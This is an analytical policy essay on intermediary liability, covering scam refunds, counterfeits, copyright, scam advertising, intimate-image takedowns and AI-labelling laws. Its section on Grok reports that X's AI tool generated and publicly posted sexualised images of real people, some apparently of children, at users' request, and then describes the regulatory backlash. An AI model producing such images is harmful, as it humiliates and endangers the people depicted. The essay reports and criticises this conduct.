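To guard against mistakes, the FCC proposed requiring a carrier to give a partner its reasons and five business days' notice before ending service. It also asked how to avoid blocking honest companies just because they share an office or a supplier with a removed one. These safeguards slow the process down, and a dishonest company can use the five days to find another carrier. But when an honest company is cut off by mistake, none of its customers' calls go through, and the customers may not know why.

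## Making marketplaces, banks and platforms responsible

Visa's complaint system worked because a bank that kept serving a seller of pirated software risked a fine. Most intermediaries have no such reason to act, since fraudulent customers bring in as much money as honest ones. Legislators can give them one by making them pay for harm their customers cause, or by penalising them for skipping certain precautions. Unlike most senders, a bank or large platform has a known address and money to lose. But an intermediary that fears a penalty may also turn away lawful customers.

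### When to hold a gatekeeper liable

In law, a gatekeeper is a firm that can block someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to serve them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set four conditions under which the law should penalise people who neither commit the misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries. First, ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct. Second, the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to prevent it. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the wrongdoer reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another gatekeeper. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

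Fake investment advertisements on a large social network easily meet the first two conditions, because the gang behind them is often abroad and the network earns money from each advertisement. The third condition depends on whether the gang can reach as many people elsewhere, and the fourth depends on how many honest advertisers the network would reject by mistake.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi had proposed a related test: place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose an advertising campaign would cheat 100 people out of £1,000 each, and three groups could each act against it.

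| Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform checks the advertiser's financial licence | £5,000 | £80,000 | £75,000 |
| Banks question customers about unusual payments | £20,000 | £50,000 | £30,000 |
| Customers research the investment themselves | £30,000 of their time | £40,000 | £10,000 |

If the law makes banks pay, they will question their customers, which is better than nothing. But the platform still has no reason to make its own check, which would be cheaper and more effective. In theory the banks could pay the platform to check, but they would have to negotiate with every platform that carries such advertisements.

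*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) casts doubt on whether legislators can establish all this in advance. It argues that penalising gatekeepers is justified only if it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than penalising the wrongdoers alone. This objection is serious when the wrongdoer is a company with assets, but weaker for robocallers and anonymous fraudsters, whom direct penalties seldom reach.

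### Four designs

Gatekeeper rules differ in what triggers payment, and so in what they reward.

| Design | When the intermediary pays | What it rewards | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after notice | It ignores a valid complaint | Removing reported material quickly | Removing lawful material, and not looking for anything else |
| Duty to verify customers | It serves somebody without the required checks | Collecting and checking documents | Accepting good forgeries |
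| Duty to reimburse victims | A customer suffers a covered loss | Reducing covered losses by any method | Disputing claims and delaying honest payments |
| Strict liability | Its service causes harm, however careful it was | Every precaution that costs less than the harm | Dropping risky customers or leaving the business |

A duty to reimburse is close to strict liability, but it usually has a maximum payment and a list of exceptions. Both kinds of rule let the firm choose its precautions, and the firm knows its own business better than a legislator does. A duty to verify is easier to enforce because an inspector only needs to check the firm's records, but a firm can comply fully without reducing the number of victims.

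### Counterfeits and specific knowledge

In 2004, the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay for letting people sell counterfeit Tiffany silver. Tiffany had bought silver jewellery on the site and judged about three-quarters of it to be fake. The courts doubted its sampling method but accepted that a significant share of the listings were counterfeit. eBay was spending up to $20 million a year on safety measures and generally removed a listing within 24 hours of a complaint.

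A federal appeals court ruled largely for eBay in 2010. It held that a marketplace is liable for its sellers' trademark infringement only if it continues to serve a seller when it knows which particular listings are infringing or has deliberately avoided finding out. Knowing in general that some sellers offer fakes is not enough.

The rule gives a marketplace a strong reason to act on complaints but little reason to search for fakes itself. Tiffany therefore had to keep monitoring eBay, at its own expense, while counterfeiters kept posting new listings. This was partly reasonable, because Tiffany could recognise its own jewellery better than eBay could, but eBay could see which sellers kept returning under new names.

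Later laws added identity checks. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers third-party sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods totaling $5,000 or more in a year. Marketplaces must collect and verify these sellers' bank details, tax numbers and contact details, and suspend sellers who do not supply them. Sellers with annual revenue of at least $20,000 on the site must also show buyers their name and address. The FTC announced its first case under the Act in September 2025, when the marketplace Temu agreed to pay $2 million.

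The EU's Digital Services Act has similar rules. Before a business can sell to EU consumers through a marketplace, the marketplace must obtain its name, address, payment account and a copy of an identity document, and make its best efforts to check them. Small marketplaces are exempt.

Evidence is lacking that these checks reduce counterfeiting. They let a brand or regulator find a seller who gave true details, but a counterfeiter can recruit a stranger and use that person's documents, or stay below the American threshold. In July 2025, more than a year after the EU rules took effect, the European Commission reported that test purchases on Temu had shown a high risk of illegal products, including unsafe baby toys. The finding was preliminary, and unsafe toys are not counterfeits, but the case shows that identified traders can still sell illegal goods.

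### Cox v. Sony

Until 2026, copyright owners had a stronger legal claim than Tiffany did. Lower courts had held that a firm could be liable if it knew about particular infringements and contributed materially to them. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an American internet provider, under this rule. A monitoring company had sent Cox over 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to alleged infringement, mostly the sharing of music files. Cox warned and suspended some subscribers but kept serving others after repeated notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

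The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment on 25 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a firm is now liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement; knowing that a particular customer will infringe is not enough. To prove intent, the copyright owner must show that the firm encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

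The ruling affects more than internet providers. The Congressional Research Service expects suits to become harder to bring against social networks, online shops, and AI companies whose users generate infringing material. But the ruling concerns copyright, so it does not directly overturn the trademark rule from Tiffany's case. It also leaves in place a separate doctrine for firms that profit directly from infringement they could have stopped, which did not apply to Cox because subscribers paid a flat fee. The Court also observed that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's conduct. Laws such as the INFORM Act impose duties expressly.

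*Cox* may also weaken the incentive to comply with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects a platform from copyright suits if it removes material after a valid notice and has a policy of dropping repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now face little risk of liability and so have little reason to comply. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the rules anyway, as extra protection.

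### Britain's refunds for scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most losses from authorised push payment (APP) scams on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. In these scams, a fraudster persuades a customer to make a bank transfer, for example by posing as the customer's bank. Before the rule, banks often refused refunds because the customer had approved the payment.

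The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half of the reimbursement. If a customer loses £10,000 and the bank deducts the permitted £100, each firm pays £4,950. The sending firm can notice that the payment is unusual for its customer. The receiving firm decides who may open an account, and a fraudster needs an account to receive the money, often one in the name of a recruited "mule" who passes it on. Before the rule, a firm with careless account checks could leave most of the cost to others.

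Many more victims now get their money back. Only ten firms joined an earlier voluntary scheme, but 60 paid refunds in the first three months of the new one (Payment Expert, 2025). Published refund rates vary because they measure different things.

| What the rate covers | Before the rule | Since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in the regulator's data | 60% | 88% |
| All APP scams, including uncovered payments | 54% | 65% |
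| Claims the scheme covers | Not applicable | 97% |

The regulator's figures come from Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) and *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The 88% rate covers October 2024 to March 2026, when victims received £316 million. The rate excludes international transfers and some other payments, so it is not directly comparable with the 60%.

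Whether the rule prevents scams is harder to establish, because any estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without it. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which estimated that mandatory refunds had reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

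Losses have since risen, with APP fraud costing victims £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). (By coincidence, this matches the total refunded since October 2024.) The consultants could still be right, because losses might have risen faster without refunds. If their estimate still holds, the rule prevents losses equal to about an eighth of the current total, which is worthwhile but far from a solution.

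Silvija Krupena of the financial crime consultancy RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that Britain had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". Her strongest evidence is that criminals still keep the money. But if Frontier's estimate is roughly right, making banks pay has also led them to stop some payments.

Critics also feared that customers would become careless if they expected refunds. FF News reports that victims in the regulator's research who got their money back said they felt more vigilant. People may overstate their own caution, but customers also made about 15% fewer covered claims in the first year than in the year before, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

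The rule's larger weakness is that it leaves out the technology platforms where many scams start. About two-thirds of APP scams begin on these platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* (2026), yet the platforms pay none of the refunds. A bank can see a customer send £5,000 to a new account, but not the advertisement with a cloned celebrity that persuaded the customer to send it. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a rule that would partly close this gap by requiring a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it to compensate the bank that refunded the victim.

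### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

In late 2025, Reuters published internal Meta documents that show how a platform weighs fraud when it does not have to compensate the victims. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reports. Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it also counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no other number.

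Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their advertisements, which it called penalty bids. Stone said that in tests, penalty bids reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue. But Meta collected the penalties, and the victims received nothing.

A calculation shows why the threshold was so high. Let *m* be the profit from an advertiser, *q* the chance that the advertiser is a fraud, *H* the victims' losses and *s* the share of those losses that the platform must pay. Keeping the advertiser is profitable as long as *m* is greater than *q* × *s* × *H*. If *m* is $1,000 and *H* is $10,000, that is true whenever *q* × *s* is less than 0.1.

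| Share of losses the platform pays | It bans the advertiser if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 10.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

With these invented numbers, Meta's threshold would suit a firm that expected to pay about a tenth of its users' losses. Full liability would protect users much better, but it would also hurt honest advertisers. Nine in ten advertisers with a 10% chance of being frauds are honest, and the platform would ignore most of the harm a ban does to them. A legislator might therefore prefer partial liability, or require a human review before a ban.

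The threat of fines did little to change Meta's incentives. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to one document, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with higher legal risk. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit and denied that Meta acted only when regulators forced it to.

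Meta's record with Chinese advertisers is the clearest sign that it could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Fewer reports may not mean fewer scams, because people may stop reporting if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's own staff estimated that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

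In September 2026, the US FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies should also cover platforms' role in promoting such scams. It wrote that platforms can "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", as Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* reported. The FTC has not yet proposed any rule text.

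### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the main American law that makes platforms responsible for AI-generated content. It covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without the depicted person's consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people request removal, and to take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

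If a student sends a fake nude image of a classmate to a group chat, the classmate can ask the platform to remove it by identifying the image, stating that it is non-consensual and giving contact details. The classmate doesn't have to show how the image was made or who posted it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it. The law is much less useful during that time, when most of the school may see the picture. A cropped or altered copy may also need a new request, because it is not identical to the original.

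The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. In May 2026 it wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. A week later it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites, which make nude images, because they appeared to offer no way to request removal. The letters state that they are not a formal finding of a violation.

Prosecutors have used the other part of the Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that an Ohio man, James Strahler, received 15 years in prison in September. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Those crimes probably account for most of the sentence, since publishing an intimate image carries a maximum of two years, or three if it shows a minor. The case involved repeated threats to identifiable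 women who went to the police, so it is weak evidence of how often prosecutors could find an anonymous poster.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its AI tool, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

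The Grok images harmed real people by humiliating them. A label would not have protected anyone, because everyone involved already knew that Grok had made them. The same company ran the tool and the network, so it could see and block the request, the photograph and the result.

Regulators responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. California's attorney general demanded that xAI, Grok's developer, stop producing the images. India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, and Indian officials later said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts.

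X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would prevent edits that put real people in revealing clothes. These changes came within weeks, long before any investigation could have ended in a fine. Public anger and the blocks in two countries probably influenced X more than the size of the eventual penalties.

The cases that followed target both the company and its users. Victims have sued xAI, and police have arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. xAI has also sued a user, according to Techdirt. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. This rule is aimed at the maker of the tool rather than the person who posts the images.

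### Duties to look for missing labels

Other laws make platforms responsible for labels. Under China's labelling measures, a platform must sort uploads into three groups. If the metadata shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform labels it AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the file as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI content.

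China has enforced these rules on a large scale. In February 2026, its internet regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 13,000 accounts and over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Its published examples included celebrity impersonations and sensational fabricated videos. The figures don't measure how many deceptive videos remained, and the regulator controls what platforms publish far more closely than a regulator in Europe or America could.

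India adopted similar rules in February 2026. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, use technical measures to check the answer, and label AI content clearly. The rules also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three after an official order. A network that knowingly lets unlabelled AI content through can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. This threat is severe but indirect, because it affects the network only if somebody then brings a case.

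California's duties for large platforms and model hosts start on 1 January 2027, and Bloomberg Law notes that the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue to enforce them. Utah's similar law protects platforms that use reasonable safeguards. This reduces the risk of a penalty for an honest technical failure, but it also lets a careless platform argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

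Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can be liable for illegal content once it has a sufficiently precise notice. The Act's separate duty to reduce systemic risks covers only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues say a missing AI Act label alone is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove a post.

| Rule | What triggers the platform's duty | Aimed at |
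|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A request from the person in the image | Harm |
| EU notice rules | A notice about illegal content | Harm |
| EU rules for very large platforms | A systemic risk | Mainly harm, with labels as one remedy |
| China's labelling measures | Metadata, a declaration or traces of AI | Missing labels |
| India's rules | A declaration and technical checks, or an official order | Both |
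| California from 2027 | Provenance data in a file, or a noncompliant model | Missing labels |

Like labels themselves, duties about labels don't work for a file whose mark somebody has removed. A rule aimed at harm covers that file too, and would also cover an intimate image made with ordinary editing software.

### Lawful posts and false notices

Platforms may face a penalty for leaving up unlawful material but usually lose almost nothing by removing a lawful post, so the cautious choice is to remove anything doubtful.

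Copyright notices provide the best record of what follows. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% were questionable in some way. Most of the requests in the sample came from automated systems, and many concerned search results, so these rates may not apply to requests from individual victims.

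Under the DMCA, a person whose post is removed can object, and the platform can then restore it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such procedure, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. Cole reports that free speech groups fear misuse of the Act's 48-hour deadline. A politician could claim that an embarrassing but lawful photograph is an intimate image, and a small site may remove it rather than investigate within two days. A simple remedy could be to let the poster appeal after removal, since restoring a wrongly deleted post is easier than recalling a humiliating image.

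Some platforms respond to liability by closing a service. In 2018, Congress removed part of platforms' legal protection for content that facilitates prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its whole personal advertisements section, and honest users lost the service. The benefit is difficult to see. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once.

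EU data cannot show how often this happens with AI content, but they show that platforms prefer removing content to labelling it. Sekwenz examined the explanations that platforms must file when they restrict a post. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 130 million explanations for removing content in the "synthetic media" category and only 1.4 million for labelling it. They acted on their own initiative in 98% of the category's cases. The category does not show that a post was removed because it was synthetic, or that the removal was wrong. But legislators who expect platforms to respond to a new duty by carefully labelling content should expect many deletions as well.

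### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. This is largely why victims of scam advertisements cannot recover their losses from the platform. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court let some users sue Meta for breaking its own promises about scams.

A 2024 California law required large platforms to block deceptive AI videos of candidates near an election. It was meant for content like the fake video of the mayor. In August 2025, a federal judge struck the law down because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute to which only Congress can make exceptions.

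Section 230 covers only information provided by another party. An AI company whose model produces an image has arguably helped to create it, so the law may protect that company less than a platform that only hosts the image. Courts have not settled this question, which matters in the suits against xAI.

The First Amendment limits even Congress's power to make platforms liable for users' speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not punish a bookseller for having an obscene book without showing that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would otherwise sell only books they had inspected. The same reasoning makes strict liability for users' posts very hard to defend, and favours rules that begin with a notice to the platform.

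A ban on tools may be unconstitutionally broad. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against technology that "nudifies" people, and xAI sued in July to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who condemns both the tools and Grok's conduct, thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. A narrower law would target images of real people who did not consent, where the harm is easier to identify.

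### Private messages and small firms

To find abuse before anybody complains, an intermediary has to inspect what its customers do. On a public marketplace, this intrudes little on privacy. In private chats, it would mean reading everyone's messages or scanning them on the phone, and an encrypted service such as WhatsApp cannot read them. The Digital Services Act forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Identity checks create another risk, since a stolen database of passports would help the fraudsters the checks are meant to stop.

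Making large firms enforce the law can also leave their own decisions unsupervised. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* argues that this approach can help regulators with few resources, but that poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". An advertiser whom Meta bans by mistake has no right to the hearing a court would give.

Liability can also favour large firms, which spread the cost of lawyers and software over more customers. Britain planned to make payment firms refund up to £415,000 per claim, but reduced the limit to £85,000 after objections from parts of the industry. A firm liable for half of the original maximum would have paid £207,500 for one victim. A large bank could easily absorb that, but several such claims might bankrupt a small firm. The lower limit protects small firms at the expense of victims who lose more than £85,000. The INFORM Act avoids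 some of the problem by exempting occasional sellers. The National Law Review describes the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of a platform as broad, so a volunteer who runs a small forum may have the same 48 hours as Instagram to act on a removal request.

### What the intermediary needs to see

Many proposals are based on the assumption that liability works best when the intermediary can observe the abuse and the harm is well defined. The cases support the second condition better than the first.

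| Case | Can the intermediary observe the abuse? | Is the harm well defined? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British banks | Only the payment | Yes, money lost | More refunds and, by one estimate, fewer scams |
| Scam advertisements on Meta | Yes, though not with certainty | Yes | Limited action without liability for losses |
| Counterfeits on eBay | Only partly, even after a complaint | Yes | Quick removal, but continual new listings |
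| Grok's images | Yes, from request to result | Mostly | New limits within weeks |
| Unlabelled AI content | Only if a mark or other trace remains | No, the label may be missing from a harmless post | Many penalties in China, unknown effect on deception |

British banks seldom see the lies fraudsters tell their customers, yet making banks reimburse victims appears to have prevented some losses. A bank can delay a suspicious payment or refuse to open an account for a likely money mule without knowing what the fraudster said. Meta sees far more of the fraud, but it kept advertisers that its own software had flagged as likely scammers. Being able to prevent harm and having a financial reason to do so therefore seem to matter more than seeing the abuse clearly. This applies to phone companies too. Lingo could have checked whether its customer had the right to use a number without listening to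 the fake Biden call.

A well-defined harm matters because somebody has to decide when the intermediary should pay. A bank statement shows how much a victim lost, and the person in an intimate image knows whether they consented. But a platform that receives a complaint about the mayor's video would have to decide whether the mayor took the money, whether the video is satire and whether voters would believe it. If it faced a large penalty for deciding wrongly, it would probably delete the video even if it was real footage of the mayor taking the money.
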